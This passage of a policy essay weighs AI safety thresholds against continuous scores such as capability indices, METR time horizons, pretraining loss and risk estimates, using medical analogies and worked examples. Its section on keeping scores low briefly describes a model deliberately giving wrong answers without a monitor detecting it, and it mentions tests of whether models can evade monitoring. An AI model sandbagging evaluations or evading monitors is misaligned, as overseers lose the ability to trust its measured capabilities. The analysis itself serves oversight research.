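Both sides can cite events from November 2026. On 9 November, Anthropic said, with some uncertainty, that its newest model did not by itself meet the company's threshold for automated AI research. The next day, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which bases this finding on what the company expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on its current models. A company determined to stay below the threshold could have waited for more data. The disclosure fits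 Karnofsky's prediction that candour would be easier once crossing a threshold no longer implied a pause. But progress had also continued, and a company about to sell shares has legal reasons to disclose such a finding.

On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models anyway, so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also delayed training its latest model by at least six weeks, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), still calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, but now argues for slowing it down. He presents Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps towards laws that would include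 speed limits on self-improving AI.

Karnofsky had not believed that any leading company would slow down significantly because of a policy like this. Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost, and a pause of six weeks may or may not qualify. The pause shows that a company can hold back without a binding rule. But Anthropic chose when to start it and can choose when to end it. Under the old policy, outsiders could at least have said in advance which conditions called for a pause.

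### Letting someone else judge

A company that is tempted to misjudge its models because crossing a threshold is burdensome can reduce the burden, as Anthropic did, or have somebody else judge the models. Psychiatry already works the second way, since clinicians diagnose other people and don't bear the consequences of the label themselves.

Payment rules can influence clinicians' diagnoses. Kielbasa, Pomerantz and colleagues (2004) gave psychologists descriptions of fictitious clients with symptoms of depression or anxiety and varied how the client would pay. The psychologists were much more likely to make a diagnosis if the client was using insurance, which generally requires one, than if the client was paying out of pocket. Payment rules can also discourage a diagnosis. Kathryn Rost and colleagues (1994) surveyed American primary care doctors, about half of whom had recently recorded a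 different diagnosis for a patient with major depression. One common reason was that insurers might not pay for treating depression. Both studies relied on what clinicians reported or said they would do, but they suggest that payment rules can lead clinicians to place patients on either side of a diagnostic threshold.

An outside judge of AI models would therefore need to be independent of the developer's money as well as its management. Anthropic's policy bars reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to anyone there. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review, and the policy also requires one when a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public report leaves out important information, so crossing the threshold still burdens the developer, though much less than a pause would.

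METR has reviewed Anthropic's reasoning on automated research even when the policy didn't require it. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 report that the risk was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, and METR said in May that it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Without outside review, Anthropic might well have left the weak argument in place.

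The next review involved a figure close to the threshold. In August, Anthropic reported that AI progress had accelerated by less than its threshold factor of 2. Zinner reports that METR, which had seen the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures and thought the public version understated the acceleration. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

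A single result of 1.97 is not evidence of bunching, since a factor rising towards 2 has to pass through 1.97. METR could at least examine the data behind that result. The November finding depends on forecasts, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the information that Anthropic's redactions kept it from making public.

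## Could a continuous score replace the thresholds?

A developer that wanted to strengthen its safeguards gradually as models became more dangerous would need a number that rises with the danger. There are four main candidates. Epoch AI and Anthropic combine benchmark results into capability indices, METR measures time horizons, OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed limits based on how well a model predicts text, and risk analysts try to estimate expected harm. Only expected harm is a measure of danger, and it is the hardest to calculate.

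### One number from many benchmarks

A single benchmark can distinguish between models only for a short time, because it can't rank weak models that all score near zero or strong models that all score near 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by combining about 40 benchmarks of different difficulty into one scale, which covers around 200 models. Epoch AI's index uses this method.

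The method assumes that each model has a single capability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a sharpness, α. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. If a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, it scores 50%. The larger α is, the faster scores climb as capability passes D.

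Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a sharpness of 0.1. A model with a capability of 150 scores σ(1), or 73%, and one with a capability of 130 scores σ(−1), or 27%. On a harder and sharper benchmark, with a difficulty of 160 and a sharpness of 0.2, the model at 150 scores σ(−2), or 12%.

In practice, researchers know only the scores, so they search for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all of them at once. This lets them compare models that have never taken the same test. If one such model scored 27% on the easier benchmark and another scored 12% on the harder one, the method rates the second model 20 points higher.

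In tests on simulated data, Ho and colleagues could also use the scale to reliably detect when progress had doubled in speed, within two to three months of the change. That would be useful to a developer worried about AI that speeds up AI research.

They acknowledge that a single number oversimplifies, that developers can improve a model's benchmark results without improving it generally, and that scores depend on how evaluators run the model. According to an online reference page titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic built its own version of the index from hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's. A limit of 155 would therefore represent a different level of capability on each index.

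### Hours of human work

METR's time horizon has a more familiar unit. As METR (2026) explains in an analysis of its own assumptions, the measure rested at that time on about 230 tasks, which take people from one second to more than 20 hours. A model attempts each task several times, and METR fits the curve

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)).

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. This is the same S-curve as in the capability index, with log h as the model's capability and log t as the task's difficulty.

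Suppose a model's horizon is 12 hours and β is 0.6. The formula gives it an 82% chance on a one-hour task and a 30% chance on a 48-hour task. Its chance falls to 80% on tasks that take a person 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6) = 1.2 hours, so it could fail a fifth of them despite its 12-hour horizon.

The estimates for individual models are very imprecise. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR reported a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% range from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the measure's main developers, writing for METR (2026), had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. The range for Claude Opus 4.6 was even wider, and by May 2026 METR was warning that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

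These ranges mostly reflect the small number of tasks. They leave out the effects of choices that METR could reasonably have made differently. Removing the tasks whose details are public would have cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop comes from a few research tasks at which Opus 4.6 was especially good. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them. Using other plausible curves lowers the horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Errors in the human times might account for another 30%, although METR can't rule out anything from zero to 60%.

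The horizon can even fall when a model gets better. METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if the model had succeeded on the few tasks shorter than 15 minutes that it failed, and the estimate dropped from 12 hours to 9. Removing those failures lets the fitted curve fall more steeply, so it reaches 50% success at a shorter task length.

*How to game the METR plot* describes a related problem with the estimate for an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model succeeded on roughly 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours, but its estimated horizon was 59 minutes because it failed every task between two and four hours. The post argues against drawing large conclusions about AI progress from just 14 samples. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* adds that tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty, which the formula doesn't account for.

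METR answers that the trend was always more important than any single model's horizon. Horizons have grown from seconds to many hours, so an error of a factor of two hardly changes the long-run doubling time. That is a good reason to use the measure to track progress over years, but it doesn't help a developer decide whether a particular model is above or below a limit, where a factor of two could easily change the result. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than their separate uncertainty ranges suggest, because an unrepresentative set of tasks tends to push all the results in the same direction.

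### Order without distance

On an interval scale, equal differences in the number mean equal differences in the thing measured. For example, going from 10°C to 20°C is the same increase in temperature as going from 20°C to 30°C. Sceptics argue that AI capability has no such scale. Existing scores may show which of two models is better, but the size of the gap between them depends largely on the assumptions behind the score.

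The S-curve in the capability index is one of those assumptions. Suppose three models score 50%, 88% and 98% on a benchmark. Changing the curve would change the gaps in capability between them, but not their order. Under the usual curve, the gap between the second and third models is 0.95 times the gap between the first and second. Under the normal distribution's S-curve, the second gap would be only three-quarters of the first. Under the Cauchy curve, which has much thicker tails and which METR has tried for its time horizons, the second gap would be more than five times the first.

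A real index is less sensitive than this example because it uses many benchmarks, and most models have middling scores on at least some of them. The selection of benchmarks is probably a bigger problem. Researchers design new benchmarks to separate current models, and from 2024 many of the new ones tested mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, at which the new reasoning models excelled. Some of that year's apparent acceleration could come from the choice of tests. The method can correct for benchmarks that separate models more sharply than older ones, but only if every benchmark follows the same S-curve.

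Time horizons may not avoid this difficulty either. They're measured in hours, which are equal units with a true zero, but an extra hour of task length may not always represent the same gain in ability. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours, and Opus 4.6's was about 7 hours longer. If capability were proportional to hours, this one upgrade would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. But the horizon doubled only about 1.3 times in that upgrade, compared with some 13 to 15 times between GPT-2, which managed tasks of a few seconds at most, and Opus 4.5. The data can't show whether hours or doublings are the right scale for capability.

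*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives direct evidence that the ranking of models can be much more reliable than the measured distances between them. It combines 4,605 benchmark scores into a quality index and uses the index to estimate how fast the price of AI of a given quality was falling. Zhu then dropped the benchmarks flagged for contamination, which means that test questions may have leaked into the models' training data. The ranking barely changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and the new. But the estimated price trend changed by 0.49 log points a year, which is large compared with the main estimate of a 0.73 log point fall per year, or roughly a halving of prices every year.

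This objection matters less for a cut-off than for claims about speed. If a developer sets a limit at some model's score, stretching or squeezing the scale never changes which models are above that limit. The objection also matters little for distances measured in time. Stretching the part of the scale between a model and a threshold to twice its length would double both the gap in points and the number of points models gain each year across it, so the gap in months would stay the same. That gap would still depend on the future pace of progress, but not on the choice of curve.

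A scale can also improve. Early mercury and alcohol thermometers gave different readings between their fixed points, and physicists eventually resolved the disagreement with better instruments and a theory of heat. AI researchers have no comparable theory of capability yet, and they have few fixed points for checking their scales.

### The argument over pretraining loss

Developers first pretrain a language model, which means training it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. The loss for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 1/4 gives 1.39, so better predictions mean a lower average loss. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens.

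In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed using this measure for shared safety standards. He argued that most modern AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict, so the key thing to track is how fast prediction improves. Developers would agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross them until they had reached a specific milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI.

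He also published OpenAI figures of a kind that developers normally keep secret. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes losses for 13 models on a sample of OpenAI's code that the company had kept out of training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast.

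Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. So most of OpenAI's progress between them must have come from later stages of training. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. He doubts this himself, but says OpenAI admits its test sample was small. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens, which can change the average loss even if the model's skill stays the same.

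Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve too and called loss an excellent research tool, but found three drawbacks in using it for a limit, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises. First, loss doesn't measure what models gain from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. Second, a developer can shift the number by changing the mix of training data or the format of the test. Third, a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

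Kaplan illustrated the first drawback with models that have similar losses but very different scores on Anthropic's capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
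| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same | 140 |

OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different data, so losses are comparable among each company's models but not between companies. Among OpenAI's models, a loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A high loss is therefore poor evidence that a model isn't capable, even though a low loss is good evidence that it is.

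This is a more serious failure than uncertain distances, because the two measures rank the models in opposite orders. Pachocki could answer that they measure different things. GPT-4.5 didn't get the extensive training in reasoning that o3 did, and might have surpassed o3 if it had. Loss would then indicate how capable a developer could make a model with later training, which also matters for safety. But a limit that ignores later training doesn't restrict one of the main ways a model can gain dangerous abilities.

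Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* uses reasoning models with public weights to estimate how much progress could continue along that route. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's index rose 52% as fast as the best scores overall, with a 95% range from 35% to 75%. If that held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. At the earlier pace of 15 points a year, a model 15 points below a dangerous level would reach it in about 23 months with the cap, instead of 12. Ivanov isn't sure that the figure would hold for the leading companies, especially if a cap led them to put all their effort into later training.

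*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* describes another drawback Kaplan sees in such a limit, which is that developers could use the wait to find better training methods (Lorica, 2026). Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, call this an overhang, because if the limit ended or a company broke it, the company could quickly catch up with where it would have been without the limit. They still support the proposal because delay gives people more time and developers might lift the limit only gradually. They would prefer it to restrict the search for better pretraining methods as well.

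Kaplan doesn't reject limits altogether. Faisal reports that Kaplan wants a capability index, taken after all training, to be used alongside two measures of specific dangers: tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

### From general ability to a particular danger

According to Larsen and colleagues, Pachocki himself says one weakness of his measure is that it is detached from practical evaluations. Perplexity doesn't measure whether a model can help someone make a weapon. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph.

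A single model's time horizon can vary greatly between kinds of task. METR found that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. It estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. A model's software horizon is therefore a poor guide to how much it could help a novice in a laboratory, where the obstacles are often physical.

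General scores do tend to rise together with specific ones, because newer models are better at most things. But this can make a general score look more useful than it is for judging models near a threshold. If a general score correlates r with a dangerous ability among all models, then among models whose general scores vary only u times as much, the correlation is

ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

Suppose the correlation between general scores and biology scores is 0.9 among all models released in the past few years. Among the leading models, whose general scores might vary a quarter as much, it would be only 0.46, assuming the relation is a straight line with the same scatter everywhere. A general index could therefore easily separate a 2023 model from a 2026 model and still be a weak guide to which of two 2026 models is better at biology.

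A developer could test whether its index predicts the results of its biology tests for models left out of the calculation. If the errors were small compared with the distance to the threshold, the index could stand in for the tests. No developer has published such a check for its weapons thresholds. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar check to compare ways of forecasting how AI agents will do on particular benchmarks, testing each method on models whose results are already known. Some of the methods first predict a general score, such as a model's rating in head-to-head comparisons, and then predict the benchmark result from it.

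Risk depends on a model's safeguards and on who may use it, as well as on its capability, so even a perfect capability score would not measure risk. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, share one underlying model and would get the same capability score, even if differences in their safeguards and permitted users made one riskier than the other.

### Estimating the harm itself

Unlike the other scores, a direct estimate of risk has units. An increase from a 1% to a 2% chance of some disaster is the same size as one from 2% to 3%, and a probability of zero means no risk. A developer needs this kind of number to apply the rule that it should add a safeguard when p is greater than C/H.

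Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, considered basing decisions on such estimates. A risk threshold might, for example, limit how many percentage points a model may add to the probability that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage. They thought this more principled than a capability threshold because it addresses the harm people want to avoid, but they considered the estimates too unreliable to decide cases on their own. They advised using risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions.

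In 2026, researchers studying cyber threats used Bayesian networks to make such estimates more systematic. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain events in which each event's probability depends on the events leading to it. An analyst can enter new evidence, such as a model's score on a hacking test, and the network recalculates every probability that depends on it.

A simple example with invented numbers shows the appeal and the difficulty of a continuous score. Suppose criminals attempt 100 attacks a year, and an attack succeeds only if they find a flaw (20%), use it to break in (50%) and avoid detection (40%). Each attack then has a 4% chance of success. If a successful attack causes $10 million in damage, the expected damage is $40 million a year. If an AI model doubles the number of attempts and raises the chance of finding a flaw to 40%, the expected damage rises to $160 million.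 An analyst can see how much each change contributes and compare the extra $120 million with the cost of a safeguard.

But the result is the product of five uncertain quantities. If each could be wrong by a factor of 2, and the errors are independent, the product could be wrong by a factor of about 2^√5, or 4.7. The damage would then be anywhere from $34 million to $750 million. If all five estimates were too optimistic by a factor of 2, the true figure would be 32 times as high, at $5 billion. The same uncertainty exists when a committee judges that a model provides "significant" help, but the calculation at least makes it visible.

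This method suits cyberattacks relatively well because they happen often, so analysts can check some of the numbers against past attacks. Biological attacks that kill thousands of people are so rare that analysts could check hardly any of the numbers this way.

### Keeping the number low

Companies normally want high scores, because good benchmark results sell models. But if a high score would bring expensive safeguards or a delay, companies have some way to get a low one on each of the four measures.

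A developer could lower its score on a capability index by letting its model underperform. The effect depends on where the model is on the curve. On the benchmark with a sharpness of 0.1, a drop from 73% to 69% corresponds to a loss of about 2 points of capability, while a drop from 98% to 95% corresponds to a loss of more than 9. A developer would have to lower many results to move an index of 40 benchmarks by that much. Still, OpenAI's tests of Astra suggest that a model can give wrong answers on purpose without a monitor detecting it. A developer could also run the tests with weaker tools or less computing time and might defend this as a way to save money.

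A developer could also lower some models' time horizons by making them more reliable at easy work, since complete success on short tasks lowered Opus 4.6's estimate by a quarter. This would involve no deception and would make the model more useful. METR could close this loophole by using a different curve, and has already tested several that are less sensitive to short tasks.

Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example for perplexity, in which a very capable model gives the letter Z a probability of zero. Its loss would be infinite on any test text containing a Z. An auditor would spot that immediately, but subtler changes would be harder to judge. If a company trained a model to predict several tokens at once, for instance, it could be unclear whether this was a better method or a way around the limit. They think competent auditors would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps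 train the model further to bring out abilities that its developer had hidden.

A risk estimate is probably the easiest to lower, because so much of it is judgement. If an analyst reduced each of the five quantities in the cyber example by 20%, the expected damage would fall by about two-thirds (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and each reduction might look reasonable on its own. Larsen and colleagues similarly say that perplexity, as a concrete number, is harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case.

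Outside checks would help with all four. Anthropic's index relies mainly on internal benchmarks, so outsiders can't recalculate it. Kaplan proposes placing independent auditors inside the companies. Pachocki's proposal doesn't specify who would judge whether a company had crossed a limit.

### Limits on a scale

Both sides in the argument over loss want to measure models on continuous scales. But a limit on a continuous scale is still a cut-off, and developers would have the same incentive to end up just on the permitted side as they do with a capability threshold. Lifting Pachocki's limit would also require a yes-or-no decision on whether the ability to monitor AI had reached the milestone.

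A numerical limit has an advantage over a written threshold because everyone can see how close a model is to it, and a committee doesn't have to interpret a word like "significantly" for each new model. Choosing the number takes judgement, but developers could choose it once, before they know which model it will affect.

A developer would have to let its response vary with the score to remove the cut-off completely. According to Faisal, Anthropic's chief executive has proposed that companies wait a set number of days before using their most advanced internal models for AI research. A graded version might require a 10-day wait for every point by which a new model beats its predecessor on an index, so a 3-point improvement would mean waiting 30 days.

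The interval-scale objection is much more damaging to a graded delay than to a single cut-off, because developers need to know how the score relates to danger across the whole scale rather than at one point. Otherwise, they will require the same 10 days for a point that adds almost nothing to the danger as for one that adds a great deal. Developers need to know the least under the simplest version of the perplexity limit, which Larsen and colleagues analyse. They would stop at the lowest loss they have already reached, for at least a few months, without having to work out where the danger begins.

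## Can a framework keep its thresholds and still record degrees?

A developer can use a threshold to decide when safeguards become compulsory and still record how far each model is from it. ICD-11 similarly combines a threshold for diagnosing personality disorder with levels of severity. AI developers have tried several such combinations, and they abandoned one of the most precise but still use several others. None of the leading companies has adopted the simplest, which is to publish every verdict with a score, a margin of error and the distance to the threshold.

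### Warnings below the threshold

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required a safety buffer, so that tests would detect danger while a model still had about a sixth of the effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) of a dangerous model. How long such a buffer lasts depends on how fast effective compute grows. At ninefold a year, the example in Anthropic's current policy, a sixfold buffer lasts 9.8 months (12 × ln 6 / ln 9). If progress doubles in speed, to 81-fold a year, it lasts 4.9 months.

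In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and that it could not confidently predict one with its techniques. It had relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but thought it might need quantitative predictions later. The revised policy dropped the sixfold figure and required Anthropic to make a case that each model was "sufficiently far" from the threshold, but gave no unit for measuring that distance.

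The same revision turned a threshold for AI that can copy itself and keep going without human help into a "checkpoint". If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would run more tests and prepare stronger safeguards faster, but wouldn't have to apply them yet. The checkpoint is not among the thresholds in the current policy. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) similarly describes thresholds as triggers for extra scrutiny, safeguards or both.

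Anthropic also stopped promising to define tests one safety level ahead, explaining in March 2025 that "Capability Thresholds do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". The company meant that thresholds for different dangers don't line up, so a single numbered level covers unlike abilities. This is closer to the psychiatric complaint that one label covers unlike patients than to the complaint that diagnoses lack natural boundaries.

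Google DeepMind uses alert thresholds, which provide a buffer that has to last only until the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or move the alert threshold. It doesn't publish a general figure for the size of the buffer.

A model can cross the alert threshold for cyberattacks and remain below the critical level. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records one such model, and ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports the same result for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. Outsiders can't tell from these results whether the later model was closer to the critical level. Because Google can reset its alert thresholds, the two models might not have crossed the same one.

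Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels in April 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a GovAI staff member, explains that these are capability thresholds in their own right, whereas an alert is a sign that a model may be approaching a critical level. A model that reaches the tracked level for stealth, for example, gets periodic risk assessments. The company adds safeguards, such as monitoring the model's reasoning, if it finds the risk from internal use unacceptable without them. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate assessments against the critical and tracked levels for weapons and for loss of control.

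METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* proposes another design, a template for developers whose models are behind the leaders. They would start with cheap preliminary tests, using a threshold for general capability and "pre-hazard" thresholds, before applying the thresholds for hazardous capabilities. A small company could then avoid expensive biology tests for a model that is plainly too weak to need them.

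### Risk Reports

Anthropic's Risk Reports, in use since February 2026, cover much more than whether a model has crossed a threshold. For each danger, the company must analyse the risk that remains after safeguards. It must also assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from rivals' models. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on that comparison, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must join the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy in approving the report.

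When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it was finding it harder to rule out that its models had crossed its threshold for automated research, so it promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. It published the first such report in February 2026, for Opus 4.6, although it had judged that model to be below the threshold. The duty to report depends on improvement over an earlier model, which is easier to establish than whether a model has crossed a line defined in words.

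Anthropic said that Risk Reports under the new policy would "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but the policy asks for reasoning and conclusions and doesn't require a number. For automated research, the first report concluded that the risk was very low. A reader can rank "very low" below "low", but if the next report uses the same phrase, the reader can't tell whether the risk has doubled.

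### More protection for some users than for others

Developers also vary safeguards according to who is using the model. In 2024, Anthropic described a planned tiered access system that would vet organisations for trustworthiness and the benefits of their work, then adjust the safeguards for those that passed. The split between Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 is a current example. OpenAI restricted Astra's most advanced cyber abilities and also trained the model to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

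Google has taken a similar approach. Riley (2026) reported in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* that defenders would get the model first, and Google DeepMind's safety report on Argon lists a trusted access scheme, the Fairwind Program, among its safeguards.

In cases like these, one model with one verdict has several levels of protection. Grading safeguards this way is sensible because the same ability is less dangerous in the hands of a hospital's security team than in an anonymous stranger's. But the verdict still doesn't record degrees. A model that narrowly missed a threshold could still go to everyone with no extra protection, unless the developer chose to act early.

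Google DeepMind's framework also grades safeguards in two other ways. The strength of its protections against misuse can depend on the size of the release, how often people have tried to misuse similar models, and what rival models already offer. The framework also recommends a security level for each critical threshold: 2+ for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI research, and 4 for one that can do all the work of a research team. The company introduced 2+ in April 2026 to give more protection against insiders and well-funded criminals than level 2 does.

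### What the law asks for

Companies can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code requires capability tiers for four dangers: weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The tiers must be "measurable" and include "at least one systemic risk tier that has not been reached". For other dangers, signatories may use different criteria only if tiers are unsuitable.

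The code allows for degrees within this structure. The tiers may also take account of "risk estimates", and signatories must apply a "safety margin" that allows for weak tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail. A company would struggle to choose a suitable margin without estimating how uncertain its tests are. A signatory could therefore publish a continuous score alongside every tier, but it couldn't replace its tiers for these dangers with one.

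California's Senate Bill 53 is more permissive. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that covers its thresholds for catastrophic risk, "which may include multiple-tiered thresholds". It must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results when it releases a new frontier model. It can report those results as a score, a tier or a sentence.

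### Two cut-offs in medicine

Doctors often use one cut-off to rule a disease out and a higher one to rule it in. When they suspect a heart attack, they measure troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. With one widely used version of the test, doctors following the European Society of Cardiology's guidelines can rule out a heart attack if the level is below 5 nanograms per litre and the pain began more than three hours earlier. They can rule one in, at least provisionally, if the level is 52 or more.

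Patients between the two cut-offs have another test an hour later. Doctors then look at the change as well as the level. A rise of 5 or more rules a heart attack in, while a first result below 12 followed by a change of less than 3 rules it out. The remaining patients stay under observation and have more tests.

Two cut-offs let doctors control two kinds of error separately. They can set the lower cut-off so that very few people with heart attacks fall below it, and the upper one so that most people above it are having a heart attack. A single cut-off forces a compromise, because lowering it to catch more heart attacks also causes more false alarms.

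Anthropic has used the same design for individual tests, such as the virology tasks it gave Claude Opus 4. For the overall verdict on a model, developers have so far used "cannot rule out" as an improvised middle category. They could make that category official by stating in advance what evidence would move a model out of it in either direction.

They would also need a deadline. A patient with an ambiguous troponin result gets another test within hours, whereas OpenAI's precautionary classification in biology has lasted more than a year. If the test is no longer informative, the developer would have to commit to a better one rather than repeat it.

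### One model, three schemes

Suppose a developer sets its threshold at 80 on a test with a standard error of 3 points, and its new model scores 76. Its models improve by about a point a month. If the developer knows nothing else about the model, there is about a 9% chance that its true score is 80 or higher.

The developer has four safeguards: filters on dangerous requests, monitoring of accounts, vetting of users who want the riskiest functions, and tighter security for the model's weights. Under a single threshold, it must apply all four once the score reaches 80. With two cut-offs, it concludes that the danger is absent below 75.1 and present above 84.9, which are 1.645 standard errors either side of 80. Between the cut-offs, it applies all four provisionally and tests again. In the graded scheme, it adds one safeguard at each of 65, 70, 75 and 80, in the order listed.

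| Scheme | What the developer reports | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | Not crossed | Nothing new |
| Two cut-offs | Unresolved | Apply all four safeguards provisionally and test again |
| Graded response | Score of 76, with a 90% range from 71 to 81; 4 points, or about four months, below the threshold | Apply the first three safeguards |

With two cut-offs, a second test could resolve the model's status. If the test is independent and equally precise, averaging the two results reduces the standard error to 2.1 points and raises the lower cut-off to 76.5. A second score of 76 would then give an average of 76 and rule the danger out, while a score of 78 would give an average of 77 and leave the model's status unresolved.

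Suppose the developer's next model, five months later, scores 81. Under the single threshold, the developer must add all four safeguards at once, although nothing in the first report indicated that they would soon be necessary. Under the graded scheme, the developer adds only the fourth. With two cut-offs, the new model is also unresolved, so the provisional safeguards stay in place.

Under the single threshold, the model at 76 gets no new protection. This is the least burdensome option, but there is a 9% chance that the model is dangerous. Using two cut-offs is the most cautious option, but the developer will probably protect a model that didn't need it. The graded scheme avoids both extremes, but it makes sense only if three safeguards are worth having at 76. The developer can know that only if it understands how danger rises below the threshold.

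The middle column of the table is largely independent of the last one. A developer with a single threshold could publish the score, range and distance from the bottom row and still do nothing until a model reaches 80. Outsiders would know that the threshold was about four months away, and if the developer later moved the threshold to 75, it could reclassify the model from the record. Recording degrees therefore doesn't require graded duties, and it takes much less knowledge of how scores relate to harm than setting graded duties does.

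### More borders to argue about

A scheme with several levels has more borders, so more models will be close to one. Suppose the model's true score is 76 and the developer repeats the test. Under the single threshold, the new result is above 80 about 9% of the time. In the graded scheme, it puts the model in a different level about 46% of the time, because the levels are only 5 points wide.

Most of those disagreements involve one safeguard instead of four. For the model at 76, the average error is 0.48 of a safeguard in the graded scheme and 0.36 under the single threshold, so the extra borders increase the error slightly. For a model whose true score is 79, the average error is 0.46 in the graded scheme and 1.48 under the single threshold. Graded levels thus produce more frequent but smaller mistakes, and do much better where the single threshold does worst.

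Borders defined in words are harder to defend. The GovAI post on Google DeepMind's framework says that the tracked and critical levels for weapons differ only in whether the harm is "significant" or "severe", and that the company doesn't explain the difference. It also says that the tracked level for stealth is vague, and that it's unclear which tests would show that a model has reached it. Still, the post supports the new levels because they bring risks under management earlier, and suggests that other companies consider something similar. Brown and Barlow found that clinicians agreed less when they used DSM-IV's severity categories, which is a reason to define any new levels more carefully than Google DeepMind did.

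### Can anyone enforce a duty that comes in degrees?

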